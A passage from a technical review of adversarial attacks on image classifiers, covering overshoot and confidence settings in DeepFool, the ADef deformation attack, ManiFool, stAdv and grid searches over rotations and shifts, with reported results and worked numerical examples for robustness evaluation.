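| Rounding at each iteration, with adjusted updates | 0.28 |

The length of 1.43 for rounding at the end looks too high. Rounding to the nearest integer should remove most of the changes in such a short perturbation, but here it made the perturbation nine times as long. Lowering half of the 268,203 values in a 299 × 299 colour image by one grey level gives a length of 1.44. Truncation would have this effect, so the program may have truncated the values at that stage. If so, the advantage of rounding at each iteration is smaller than it appears from the table.

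Even so, BP found valid integer images at an average distance of 0.28. DDN, which also rounds at each iteration, succeeded on every image, at an average distance of 0.43, compared with 0.28 without rounding. Zhang and colleagues did not test DeepFool here, so they don't report the overshoot it would need.

Whether to round depends on what the evaluator is measuring. Rounding only adds error to a measurement of the distance to the boundary for real-valued inputs. To test whether an attacker could upload a misclassified image, the evaluator should compute the success rate from the saved files. Bu and colleagues recommend measuring attack success on integer images.

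### Requiring a minimum confidence

DeepFool usually leaves the new class only slightly ahead. In one example from *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation* (Labib, Mondal and Manab, 2023), it changed the predicted class of an image from "goose" to "albatross", with a confidence (softmax probability) of 48.57% for "albatross" and 48.51% for "goose".

Requiring a minimum confidence p also sets a minimum margin. The other classes share at most 1 − p of the probability, so the new class's score must exceed each of theirs by at least ln(p/(1 − p)). This margin is 0 for p = 0.5, about 2.2 for p = 0.9 and about 2.9 for p = 0.95.

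The overshoot needed to reach that margin differs from image to image. For a linear classifier with two classes, it is the required margin divided by |f(x₀)|. Reaching 95% confidence takes η = 0.15 if the new class starts 20 points behind, but η = 0.59 if it starts 5 points behind. A confidence threshold therefore lengthens the perturbation by a larger proportion when the input's score was already close to the boundary.

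The threshold also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all scores by 10 doesn't move the boundary, but it cuts the extra distance needed for 95% confidence to a tenth. A fixed η lengthens the perturbation by the same percentage at either scale.

#### Targeted DeepFool

Labib and colleagues' attack, Targeted DeepFool, linearises only the margin between the original class and a chosen target, so it doesn't need to compare all the boundaries as the original DeepFool does. It continues until the classifier predicts the target with at least a set minimum confidence, or until it has taken 100 iterations. In a later version of the paper, Labib and colleagues renamed the attack Enhanced Targeted DeepFool to distinguish it from an earlier targeted version by Gajjar and colleagues.

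The published step formula uses the absolute value of the margin, so the attack keeps moving in the same direction after it crosses the boundary, whereas a root finder would turn back. If the margin is linear, each further step doubles it. Five more steps take a margin of 0.1 to 3.2, which is enough for 95% confidence with two classes. The attack tends to exceed the threshold because the last step can take the margin to almost twice the required amount.

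Labib and colleagues measured the cost of several thresholds. They express the change to an image as its ℓ2 distance from the original, divided by the largest possible distance. On ImageNet, the averages were:

| Minimum confidence | Success rate | Image change | Confidence reached | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1.44% | 0.35 | 23 |
| 0.50 | 99% | 1.55% | 0.66 | 24 |
| 0.70 | 99% | 1.73% | 0.81 | 26 |
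| 0.90 | 98% | 2.03% | 0.94 | 29 |

A threshold of 0.90 made the average perturbation 41% larger than with no threshold. The increase was about 50% on satellite images (EuroSAT), 25% on images of skin lesions (HAM10000) and 24% on traffic signs (GTSRB). The success rate fell by at most two percentage points on any dataset. The authors call the additional perturbation negligible. That is reasonable as a description of how the image looks, since a standard measure of visual similarity hardly changed, but an increase of 24% to 50% is large for a measurement of robustness.

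The overshoot was 0.02 throughout, so these increases come from the confidence rule and not from a larger η. A rule that stops as soon as the threshold is met might produce smaller increases, since the average confidence reached was well above most of the thresholds.

Labib and colleagues ran their main experiments on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with random target classes and a minimum confidence of 0.95. The average image change was 2.14% for ResNet-50 and 11.27% for a vision transformer, with success rates of 97% and 89%. They describe the transformer as highly robust to the attack, but a network that rarely gives confident predictions would also need a large change to reach 95% confidence, even if its boundary were close. Comparing the networks without the confidence threshold would distinguish between these explanations.

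### Transfer to other networks

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a network that the attacker didn't use to compute it. Going further past the boundary of the network the attacker did use can help the example transfer, because the other network's boundary may be slightly farther away or at a different angle.

Suppose both networks have flat boundaries 1 unit from the input, and the directions to these boundaries differ by 60 degrees. A perturbation aimed straight at the first boundary needs a length of 1/cos 60°, or 2 units, to reach the second. The overshoot η must therefore exceed 1 to cross both boundaries, so 0.02 is far too small. If the directions differ by 90 degrees or more, no overshoot will cross the second boundary.

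The resizing experiment by Jetley and colleagues is consistent with this, since longer DeepFool perturbations fooled their modified network more often. However, their two networks differed only in the resizing step. Networks with different architectures or training data may have less similar gradients, and lengthening the perturbation would then help less.

### Detection

Some detectors reduce small variations in an image and check whether the prediction changes. An adversarial example that is barely across the boundary should be easy to catch this way, because even slightly weakening the perturbation can return the image to its original class. Going further past the boundary should help the example pass this check, but it also makes the perturbation larger, which may expose the example to detectors that look for unusual changes in the image itself. Zhang and colleagues describe the size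 of a perturbation as a weak measure of how easy the perturbation is to detect.

*Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) rounds pixel values much more coarsely than an image file does. In a small test on 100 MNIST digits with fast gradient examples, reducing each image to two grey levels worked best, with an F1 score of 96.43%. This score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. No single number of levels suited every image, so the method uses two, four or six, depending on how varied the grey values are. The F1 score was 95.68% for less varied images and 85.80% for the most varied.

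The fast gradient method moves an image by a preset amount, which may take it far past the boundary or leave it short of it. These scores therefore don't show how detection changes with the overshoot. To measure that, an evaluator could run the same detector on DeepFool examples at several values of η and report the detection rate and perturbation size.

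## ADef: moving pixels instead of changing their values

The attacks described so far add numbers to pixel values and measure the change with a pixel norm. *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) keeps DeepFool's linearised step but applies it to pixel positions. The attack bends the image slightly, so that each new pixel value comes from a nearby point in the original image.

### Why a slight shift is a large perturbation

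Suppose a row of pixels crosses from a dark area to a light one, with values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Shifting the image one pixel to the left changes the row to 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. A viewer would hardly notice, but one value has changed by 1, the most the pixel range allows. In an image of alternating black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, the same shift inverts every value. For a 28 × 28 image, that perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 28, the longest possible.

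Alaifari and colleagues illustrate this with three changes to an MNIST digit: a shift of two pixels along one axis and one along the other, a 10-degree rotation, and a slight bend. Each resulting image is far from the original in ℓ∞. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) also observe that small rotations and other spatial changes can fool a classifier and escape human notice, even though they produce images far from the original in pixel norms. A search limited to perturbations with small pixel norms would miss such images.

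### The deformed image and its size

A deforming vector field τ gives every pixel position p a small displacement τ(p), with a horizontal and a vertical part. The deformed image is

x^τ(p) = x(p + τ(p)).

The point p + τ(p) usually lies between pixels, so the program interpolates. If a pixel has the value 0.2, its right-hand neighbour has 0.7, and the displacement is 0.4 pixels to the right, linear interpolation gives 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40. The picture moves in the opposite direction to the displacement, so taking every value from one pixel further right shifts the picture to the left.

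With linear interpolation, new pixel values lie between existing ones, so a deformed image stays within the permitted range and needs no clipping. Cubic interpolation can go slightly outside the range.

Alaifari and colleagues measure a deformation by its largest displacement:

‖τ‖_T = the largest value of ‖τ(p)‖₂ over all positions p.

If the pixel that moves farthest has the displacement (0.6, 0.8), the field has a size of 1 pixel.

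This size describes the field rather than the distance between two images. In a blank corner, a field can move the sampling points by several pixels without changing the image, and Alaifari and colleagues point out that two fields of different sizes may produce the same deformed image. The measure also doesn't account for whether neighbouring pixels move together. Shifting a whole photograph by three pixels counts as three times as large as moving random pixels by one pixel each, although the random displacements would look much worse.

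The effect of a deformation also depends on how much fine detail the image has. *Generalized moduli of continuity under irregular or random deformations via multiscale analysis* (2021) considers networks whose output changes by at most a constant times the change in their input. It proves that their output is stable when the largest displacement is small compared with the scale of the signal, and can be unstable when the displacement is much larger than that scale. The same ‖τ‖_T, such as one pixel, can therefore be a mild change to a broad, smooth shape but a severe change to a fine texture.

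### The linearised step for a deformation

The attack uses the chain rule to estimate how a displacement changes the margin function f. Moving a pixel's sampling point changes the pixel's value by roughly the image's slope times the displacement. Multiplying that change by the corresponding entry of the gradient ∇f(x) gives the approximate change in f.

For a greyscale image, let w(p) be the gradient entry for the pixel at p, and let ∇x(p) be the image's slope there, in brightness per pixel of movement. The slope has a horizontal and a vertical part, which the program estimates from the differences between neighbouring pixels. Then

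f(x^τ) ≈ f(x) + Σ α(p)·τ(p), where α(p) = w(p)∇x(p).

The sum runs over all pixels. In a colour image, all three colour values of a pixel move together, so α(p) is the sum of this product over the three channels.

Setting the approximation to zero gives a single equation with two unknowns per pixel, so it has many solutions. Alaifari and colleagues take the least-squares solution, which minimises the sum of the squared displacements:

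τ = |f(x)| α / Σ‖α(p)‖².

This is DeepFool's ℓ2 step with α in place of the gradient. Gauksson's master's thesis, *Adversarial perturbations and deformations for convolutional neural networks* (2017), derives the method for images as continuous functions rather than grids of pixels. Alberti's lecture slides, *Adversarial deformations for DNNs* (2019), show this continuous version, which has an integral in place of the sum. Gauksson also estimated the classifier's derivatives numerically from its outputs, to imitate an attacker who cannot see inside the network.

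The least-squares step does not minimise ‖τ‖_T, the size reported in the ADef paper. Suppose f = −1 and two pixels have α values of 1 and 2 along a row. The least-squares displacements are 0.2 and 0.4, so the size is 0.4 pixels. Moving both pixels by 0.333 would also close the gap and reduce the size to 0.333. If one pixel has an α of 1 and a hundred others have an α of 0.1, the least-squares size is 5.5 times the smallest possible one. The field with the smallest ‖τ‖_T moves every pixel with a non-zero α equally far, but the directions may vary sharply from pixel to pixel, so it could look rougher.

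### Two pixels, one of them in a flat area

Consider two pixels that can move only along their rows. The image's slope is 0.5 at one and 0 at the other, the score gradients are 2 and 3, and f = −0.4. The products are α = (1, 0), so

τ = 0.4 × (1, 0) / 1 = (0.4, 0).

The pixel on the slope moves by 0.4 pixels, which raises its value by 0.2 and f by 0.4, exactly to the boundary. The other pixel has the larger score gradient but stays where it is, because its neighbours have the same value and moving it would change nothing. DeepFool would change that pixel more than the one on the slope, with a step of about (0.062, 0.092) in pixel values.

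For the same reason, ADef's fields concentrate on edges, where brightness changes quickly. On a handwritten digit, they mostly move the outline of the strokes.

Now let f be −1.2. The step becomes 1.2 pixels, but suppose the row rises for only one pixel and is flat after that. The value at the moving pixel can then rise by at most 0.5, which raises f by 1, to −0.2. No overshoot makes this attack succeed, because a larger displacement only takes the value from farther along the flat stretch. Another iteration doesn't help either, because no higher value is nearby and the other pixel can't contribute. DeepFool could still cross the boundary by raising the pixel's value directly, if the permitted range leaves room.

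The example uses a linear classifier, for which DeepFool needs only one step. ADef's problem is still nonlinear, because an image is not a linear function of position. With linear interpolation, the slope can change at every pixel, so a step of more than about one pixel may use slopes that no longer apply.

### Smoothing the field

The basic step treats every pixel separately, so neighbouring pixels can move in conflicting directions and make an edge look ragged. ADef can prevent this with a Gaussian filter S, which replaces each displacement with a weighted average of the displacements around it.

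Smoothing the finished field would generally break the equation, and the step would no longer reach the linear boundary. ADef instead searches only among fields of the form τ = Sv. Because the filter is symmetric, Σ α·Sv equals Σ Sα·v. The shortest v that closes the gap is |f(x)| Sα / ‖Sα‖², where ‖Sα‖² is the sum of squares over all pixels. Applying the filter to v gives

τ = |f(x)| S²α / ‖Sα‖².

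This field is smooth and still satisfies the linear equation.

Smoothing can require larger displacements. Suppose three neighbouring pixels in a row have α values of 1, −1 and 1, all other values are 0, and f = −0.4. Without smoothing, the pixels move by 0.133, −0.133 and 0.133. With a filter whose weights are ¼, ½ and ¼, they move by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. The middle pixel moves the wrong way because the filter keeps its displacement close to those of its neighbours, and the outer two must move more than twice as far to compensate. Both displacement fields bring f to 0 under the linear approximation.

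### The algorithm

ADef starts with the original image and repeats these steps until the classifier changes its decision:

1. Compute the slopes of the current image y and the gradients of the candidate classes' margin functions.
2. For each candidate class, calculate α and the smoothed field.
3. Pick the field with the smallest ‖τ‖_T.
4. Resample y with that field.

ADef considers a chosen number of candidate classes, those whose scores are closest to the original class's. For each one, it finds the deformation field with the smallest sum of squared displacements. It then picks the class whose field has the smallest maximum displacement, even if another class's field has a smaller sum of squares. As in DeepFool, the chosen class can change between iterations.

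The printed algorithm has no overshoot and no limit on iterations, so it can run forever, as DeepFool's published loop can. This happens, for instance, when an image gets stuck as in the two-pixel example. Alberti's slides give the same kind of loop, also without an overshoot.

*Gradient-based attacks*, part of the documentation for the Foolbox attack library, lists three settings for ADef: the maximum number of iterations (100), the width of the Gaussian filter and the number of candidate classes. None of them sets the overshoot. The documentation also gives two different defaults for the filter width, 1 in the code signature and 0 in the description. Evaluators who use Foolbox should state the width explicitly and not assume that the software applies the overshoot used in the ADef experiments.

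### Lengthening the whole field

Although the printed loop omits it, Alaifari and colleagues do propose an overshoot for attacks that end on the boundary. They add up the fields from all n steps,

τ* = τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ,

multiply the sum by 1 + η, and use the result to resample the original image once. The overshoot thus applies to the total field, as it applies to the total perturbation in DeepFool.

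With DeepFool, the steps add up exactly. With deformations, they don't, because the second step resamples an image that the first step has already deformed. After two steps, the value at p comes from the point

p + τ₂(p) + τ₁(p + τ₂(p)),

while the sum uses τ₁(p). Suppose τ₁ is 0.4 at p and falls evenly to 0 at the next pixel to the right, and τ₂(p) is 0.5. The true total displacement is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 pixels, but the sum is 0.9. The two agree if the first field is constant, and they are close if it is smooth and the later steps are short. Alaifari and colleagues say that the sum is a good approximation when the number of iterations is moderate.

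Repeated interpolation also blurs the image. If every sampling point in a row of zeros with a single 1 moves half a pixel to the right and then half a pixel back, the fields cancel and τ* is zero. But each resampling averages neighbouring pixels, so the single 1 becomes 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Some of ADef's effect on a classifier could therefore come from blur, which the reported size ‖τ*‖_T does not measure.

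The overshoot step resamples the original image only once, which removes this extra blur. Even with η = 0, its result therefore differs slightly from the image at the end of the loop, and may lie on either side of the boundary. The overshoot has to make up for this difference as well as any gap left by the linearised steps.

As with DeepFool, too large an η can make the attack fail. Suppose one pixel has a score gradient of 2, f = −0.9, and the row rises by 0.5 to a peak one pixel away and then falls at the same rate. The step is 0.9 pixels, which lands on the boundary. The overshoot gives:

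| η | Displacement | Rise in pixel value | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.450 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 1.08 | 0.460 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 1.17 | 0.415 | −0.07 |

With η = 0.3, the sampling point goes past the peak and the classifier predicts the original class again. For thin lines and fine textures, a suitable η may therefore have an upper limit as well as a lower one.

An evaluator can find the overshoot each image needs by scaling τ* by different factors t and resampling the original image for each one. If t = 1 already changes the decision, a line search over smaller t can shorten the field. Otherwise, the evaluator can raise t in small steps until the decision changes, and the overshoot η needed is t − 1. Each tested image is resampled from the original only once, so t‖τ*‖_T is the exact size of its deformation.

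### Results on networks without adversarial training

Alaifari and colleagues attacked all correctly classified images in the MNIST test set and the ImageNet validation set. Their settings were:

| Setting | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoot η | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation of the Gaussian filter | 0.5 pixels | 1 pixel |
| Candidate classes | all nine others | runner-up only |

They counted an attack as successful if it changed the decision and ‖τ*‖_T was at most 3 pixels. The averages below include only the successes, and the largest pixel change is on a scale from 0 to 1:

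| Network | Accuracy before attack | Success rate | Average ‖τ*‖_T | Average largest pixel change | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CNN | 99.41% | 99.90% | 1.086 | 0.693 | 9.78 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 77.56% | 98.94% | 0.598 | 0.204 | 4.05 |
| ResNet-101 (ImageNet) | 76.97% | 99.78% | 0.556 | 0.188 | 4.18 |

The experiments in the later version of the paper use four models, including two MNIST networks, MNIST-A and MNIST-B. On all four, most fields were well below the 3-pixel limit before any adversarial training.

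ADef can produce images outside the usual ℓ∞ limits. The ADef paper gives these limits as 0.1 to 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 to 16/255 for ImageNet. ADef's average on Inception-v3 is about 52/255, more than three times the upper ImageNet limit. Some deformations change pixel values much less. Alberti shows one that changes no pixel by more than 0.027, or about 7/255, but makes the classifier label a ptarmigan as a partridge.

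Fooling the ImageNet classifiers took smaller displacements than fooling the MNIST network, even though ImageNet images are much larger. The average field was 3.9% of the image width on MNIST, 0.25% on ResNet-101 and 0.20% on Inception-v3. The ImageNet attacks considered only the runner-up class, so comparing more classes might have produced even smaller fields.

#### How to read the 3-pixel limit

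Three pixels are about 1% of the width of a 299-pixel-wide Inception-v3 input, but 11% of the width of an MNIST image. Alaifari and colleagues defend the three-pixel limit for high-resolution images with smooth fields. On MNIST, a field close to the limit might change a digit so much that a person would agree with the new label. One of their examples is a 4 whose top has curved slightly towards the shape of a 9.

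The limit also applies to τ* without the factor 1 + η. If the attack used the overshoot, a field counted as 3 pixels moved some pixel by 3.6 pixels on MNIST or 3.3 on ImageNet. The average of 1.086 on MNIST would rise to 1.304 if every image had needed the overshoot. The largest pixel change is computed from the final output, so it includes any overshoot. An evaluator who compares ADef with another deformation attack should measure the field that produced the final image.

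### How much these results reveal about η

Under the experiment's other settings, η = 0.2 on MNIST and η = 0.1 on ImageNet were large enough for ADef to succeed on almost every image. There is little room for improvement, since ADef failed on only about 10 images on MNIST, 85 on ResNet-101 and 410 on Inception-v3. Some failures may be misclassified images whose fields exceeded 3 pixels, which a larger η would not fix.

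The results don't show that the attack needed such large overshoot values. It used the overshoot only when it converged to the boundary, and the paper does not report how often that happened. The overshoot could have been essential if most images stopped on the boundary, but if most crossed without the overshoot, η = 0.02 could have given almost the same success rates.

The two experiments also don't show that MNIST requires twice as much overshoot as ImageNet, because they differ in the networks, the image resolution, the filter and the candidate classes as well. MNIST needed larger displacements and more than twice as many iterations, which should make the sum of the fields a poorer approximation of the true deformation. That would be a reason to use a larger η for MNIST, but the paper gives no reason for the choice.

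The ADef paper reports no experiment in which only η changes. The abstract of Gauksson's thesis doesn't mention one either. It describes a comparison between a widely used digit classifier and a more robust one built on predefined wavelet filters, and a way to reduce the number of queries needed for numerical derivatives. To test the effect of η directly, one could save τ* for each image, apply several values of η to that same field, and record the success rate and (1 + η)‖τ*‖_T for each value. Images that the loop had already pushed across the boundary should be listed separately, because including them would hide the effect.

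### What smoothing costs

Alaifari and colleagues did vary the Gaussian filter. They repeated the Inception-v3 experiment with five standard deviations, where 0 means no smoothing:

| Standard deviation | Success rate | Average ‖τ*‖_T | Average largest pixel change | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.12% | 0.527 | 0.163 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 98.94% | 0.598 | 0.204 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 95.91% | 0.769 | 0.257 | 3.96 |
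| 4 | 86.66% | 0.963 | 0.313 | 4.38 |
| 8 | 67.54% | 1.168 | 0.369 | 5.48 |

Raising the smoothing parameter from 0 to 1 lowered the success rate by only 0.18 percentage points and reduced the iterations needed by more than one per image, perhaps because the linear approximation works better when neighbouring pixels move together. Stronger smoothing required larger fields and caused many more failures, as expected when the filter stops pixels from moving independently.

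The averages understate how much the fields grew, because they leave out every failure. If all the failures were misclassified images with fields just over 3 pixels, including them would raise the average from 0.527 to about 0.55 without smoothing, and from 1.168 to about 1.76 at a standard deviation of 8. The average would then more than triple from the weakest setting to the strongest, instead of slightly more than doubling.

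The drop to 67.54% also depends on the 3-pixel limit, which may be too strict for smooth fields. Alaifari and colleagues note that this limit can be a conservative measure of success for such fields, and show a photograph of a recreational vehicle that counts as a failure at a standard deviation of 8. A smooth displacement of four pixels may be harder to see than a ragged one of two. The share of images that change class at any field size would show whether smoothing prevents misclassification or only increases the displacement needed. Jordan and colleagues limit attacks by perceptual similarity scores, which is another way to compare rough and smooth fields.

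### Targeted deformations

To target a particular class, ADef keeps only that class as a candidate and continues until the classifier predicts it. Alaifari and colleagues show one ImageNet image deformed so that the classifier predicts the class it originally ranked second, and deformed again so that it predicts the class it ranked last of 1,000. To get more varied labels, they also target the 50th most likely class for a set of images on ResNet-101.

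In Alberti's example of a photograph of a fig, an untargeted attack changed the label to "grocery store" with a field of 0.897 pixels. A targeted attack needed 2.599 pixels, almost three times as much, to change it to "gazelle", and the largest change in pixel value rose from 0.301 to 0.595. The targeted field is close to the 3-pixel limit, so the success rate for such distant targets could depend heavily on where an evaluator sets that limit. The published examples show single images and don't include a success rate for targeted attacks.

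The overshoot may not make a targeted attack succeed if the target class ties with the original class while a third class scores higher than both. ADef computes the deformation field using only the margin between the target and the original class, so scaling the field up won't necessarily raise the target's score above the third class's.

### Adversarial training with deformations

Alaifari and colleagues also trained two copies of each of their two MNIST networks, one against PGD and the other against ADef. They then attacked all four copies with ADef, using the same settings as before, and with PGD, using 40 iterations, a step size of 0.01 and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3.

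The copies trained against PGD resisted ADef better than the copies trained against ADef itself, although one would expect training on deformations to protect best against deformations. The authors judged only the PGD-trained MNIST-A to be truly robust to ADef, so PGD training did not protect both architectures equally well.

A partial explanation is that small deformations are also small pixel perturbations. With linear interpolation and pixel values from 0 to 1, a displacement of d pixels along one axis changes each pixel's value by at most d. If the PGD training used the same limit of 0.3 as the attack, it covered every horizontal or vertical displacement of up to 0.3 pixels, along with many changes that no deformation could produce. The explanation is only partial because ADef's average field on MNIST-CNN was more than three times that size.

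The two kinds of training also differ in when the attack stops. PGD uses its whole limit to increase the classifier's loss, while ADef stops soon after the decision changes. ADef training may therefore have used weaker examples, so the comparison does not separate the effect of moving pixels from that of stopping early. Training on ADef fields enlarged to several fixed sizes would help to separate the two, as long as the digits remained recognisable.

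Resisting ADef also doesn't prove that a network resists deformations in general. If PGD training causes gradient masking, it distorts α too, and ADef can miss a deformation that would fool the network. Alaifari and colleagues say that similar tests on ImageNet are needed before the result is conclusive.

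## Rotations, shifts and other deformations

ADef can move every pixel separately. Many real changes to an image are more regular, such as those caused by a slightly tilted camera or an off-centre object. A rotation has one parameter, a shift has two, and an affine transformation, which can also scale and shear the image, has six. Because there are so few parameters, an attacker can linearise the classifier over them or simply try many transformations.

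### ManiFool's step

In *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) adapted DeepFool's approach to families of transformations such as rotations and shifts. Their attack, ManiFool, searches for the smallest transformation in a chosen family that changes the network's decision.

Let J be a matrix with one column per parameter, giving the rate at which each pixel value changes as that parameter increases. A small parameter change θ then changes the image by about Jθ and the margin by about ∇f(x)ᵀJθ. With f negative before the decision changes, ManiFool moves the parameters in the direction

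u = (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇f(x).

Among the image changes that the family can produce, this one raises the margin fastest per unit of ℓ2 length.

Suppose the family contains horizontal shifts and rotations. A shift of 1 pixel changes the image by a length of 5 and raises the margin by 10. A rotation of 1 degree changes the image by a length of 2 and raises the margin by 4. If the two image changes are at right angles, u = (10/25, 4/4), or 0.4 pixels of shift per degree of rotation. With f = −2, a step to the linear boundary would shift the image by 0.1 pixels and rotate it by 0.25 degrees, a change of length 0.71. Following the margin's gradient in the parameters, (10, 4), would require a change of length 0.87 to reach the same boundary. That step would also depend on whether angles are in degrees or radians.

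ManiFool uses this direction but replaces DeepFool's step length with the one that raises the margin most, which it finds by search. It then adds momentum, a fixed fraction of the previous step. Kanbak and colleagues found that both changes improved accuracy and made the attack less likely to get stuck. A matrix exponential then turns the parameters into a true transformation. Without it, a rotation step would move each pixel in a straight line and slightly enlarge the image.

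ManiFool resamples the current image at each step and stops as soon as its class changes. It has no overshoot factor, but its steps do not shrink in proportion to |f| as DeepFool's do. However, the step length that raises the margin most may carry the image well past the boundary. If the margin in the example kept rising up to three times the linearised step, ManiFool would move that whole distance in one step. The published algorithm does not shorten the final deformation, so an evaluator should bisect the last step.

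When there are more than two classes, ManiFool runs once for each of the highest-scoring alternative classes and keeps the smallest successful transformation. DeepFool instead chooses its target class afresh at every step.

### Distance along the transformed images

Shifts are measured in pixels and rotations in degrees, so their sizes can't be compared directly. The ℓ2 distance between the original and transformed images measures both on the same scale, but it can stop growing as the transformation gets larger. For example, if a single white pixel (value 1) moves along a black row (value 0), the two images are √2 apart whether it moves one pixel or ten.

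ManiFool instead measures the length of a path through the transformed images. For the white pixel, with linear interpolation, that length is √2 per pixel moved. Kanbak and colleagues cut the direct path from the original to the final image into small pieces, add up their ℓ2 lengths and divide the total by the ℓ2 norm of the original image. They use η for the size of these pieces, not for overshoot. The direct path may not be the shortest, so the estimate can be too large.

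They compared ManiFool with Manitest, an earlier method that searches a grid of transformations outwards from the original image and is guaranteed to find the smallest successful one on the grid. The test used 1,000 MNIST images and a small convolutional network:

| Transformations | ManiFool, mean distance | Manitest, mean distance | ManiFool, time | Manitest, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.6 s | 2.7 s |
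| Shifts and rotations | 1.40 | 1.33 | 3.6 s | 23.9 s |
| Shifts and scaling | 1.41 | 1.32 | 6.2 s | 34.6 s |
| Shifts, rotations and scaling | 1.26 | 1.25 | 3.1 s | 29.5 s |

ManiFool's distances were 1% to 9% larger. This excess includes the error from both poor directions and steps that went too far, so neither problem was severe on this network.

Manitest was too slow for large networks, so the ImageNet results were not checked against it. On 5,000 images, deeper networks were more robust within the ResNet and VGG families, but VGG-16 was more robust than the deeper ResNet-18.

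Kanbak and colleagues also fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on affine transformations that ManiFool had found. One extra pass through the data raised the mean distance from 1.13 to 1.78. Fine-tuning on random transformations of similar size raised it to 1.55, and fine-tuning on the original images gave 1.10. ManiFool provided both the training examples and the distance measurement, but the network also became more robust to random transformations.

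### A smoothness penalty instead of a projection

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, let every pixel move, as ADef does, but do not project onto a linear boundary. Their targeted attack, stAdv, uses the optimiser L-BFGS to minimise

max(−m, κ) + c · R.

Here m is the target class's score minus the highest other score, and κ is a confidence setting. R sums the differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels, and c is the penalty weight, which Xiao and colleagues call τ.

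The confidence setting κ plays the same role as the overshoot. With κ = 0, the value in their experiments, the first term stops falling when the target class ties for the highest score. In the printed formula, κ must be −1 for the target to lead by 1, and a positive κ lets the attack stop before the target has the highest score.

Lowering the penalty weight c can make a failed attack reach the boundary, but it does not push a successful one further past it. Suppose m starts at −2 and rises by 4 per pixel of displacement, while R rises by 10. Until the tie, each pixel lowers the first term by 4 and adds 10c to the penalty. If c is below 0.4, the minimum is at the tie, 0.5 pixels. If c is above 0.4, the minimum is at zero and the attack leaves the image unchanged. Setting κ = −1 moves the minimum past the boundary, to 0.75 pixels, which corresponds to η = 0.5.

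An exact minimum with κ = 0 leaves the top two classes tied, so success depends on the optimiser ending slightly past that point. This was rarely a problem. With c = 0.05, stAdv succeeded on at least 99.95% of images for each of three MNIST networks, and on 99.56% and 98.84% for two CIFAR-10 networks. ADef's success rates count only deformation fields of up to 3 pixels, so they are not comparable with these. The penalty R in stAdv sets no such limit, because it is zero for a uniform shift of the whole image, however large.

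Xiao and colleagues also showed 93 people pairs of images, each with an original and an altered version, for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. They chose the altered image 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The deformation fields may still be less smooth than the penalty is meant to make them. In tests for *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021), this kind of attack tended to rearrange pixels within small regions, whatever the penalty weight.

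### Trying rotations and shifts on a grid

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the image width. They compared three searches: 200 gradient steps on the classifier's loss, the worst of 10 random transformations, and a grid of 775 combinations. The share of images still classified correctly was:

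| Network | No attack | Gradient steps | Worst of 10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, trained on random rotations and shifts | 65.96% | 66.05% | 50.62% | 32.90% |

Trying ten random transformations reduced accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did on every network in the table. On the last network, accuracy was slightly higher after the gradient attack than before it, presumably because the attack starts from a random transformation and never goes back to the original image.

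Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss over rotations and shifts and found many low local maxima, along with large flat regions on MNIST. They doubt that ManiFool gets close to the true minimum on such a surface. Their gradient attack lacks ManiFool's momentum and step-length search, so its failure does not prove that ManiFool fails too. The comparison with Manitest suggests that ManiFool does get close, but only for one small MNIST network.

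A grid needs no overshoot because it tests points on both sides of the boundary, but its spacing limits its precision. Here the rotations are 2 degrees apart, and the shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet. If the smallest successful rotation is 5.1 degrees, the grid finds 6 degrees, an excess of 18%. It could also miss that rotation, because the successful angles do not form a continuous range. The spacing seems to matter little for accuracy under attack. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports only minor reductions in this accuracy from a finer grid of 7,500 transformations.

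An evaluator can measure distances by trying the grid points in order of size, then bisecting between the smallest one that succeeded and a smaller one that failed.

### Errors from interpolation

According to *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations* (Bounja and Sakat, 2026), interpolation causes another problem for linearised steps over deformations. With linear interpolation, a pixel's value can change at a different rate when its sampling point moves left than when it moves right.

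Suppose three neighbouring pixels have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The slope at the middle pixel, estimated as half the difference between the outer two, is 0.2 per pixel. But moving right raises the value by only 0.1 per pixel, while moving left lowers it by 0.3. To raise the value by 0.02, a linearised attack would move the sampling point 0.1 pixels to the right and achieve only half the increase. It would need an overshoot of η = 1 to achieve the full increase, and a shorter step would have the same relative error.

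The attack then resamples the image and linearises again at the pixel positions, so the error can recur. If each step closed half the remaining gap, an overshoot of 0.02 would be enough only after six steps.

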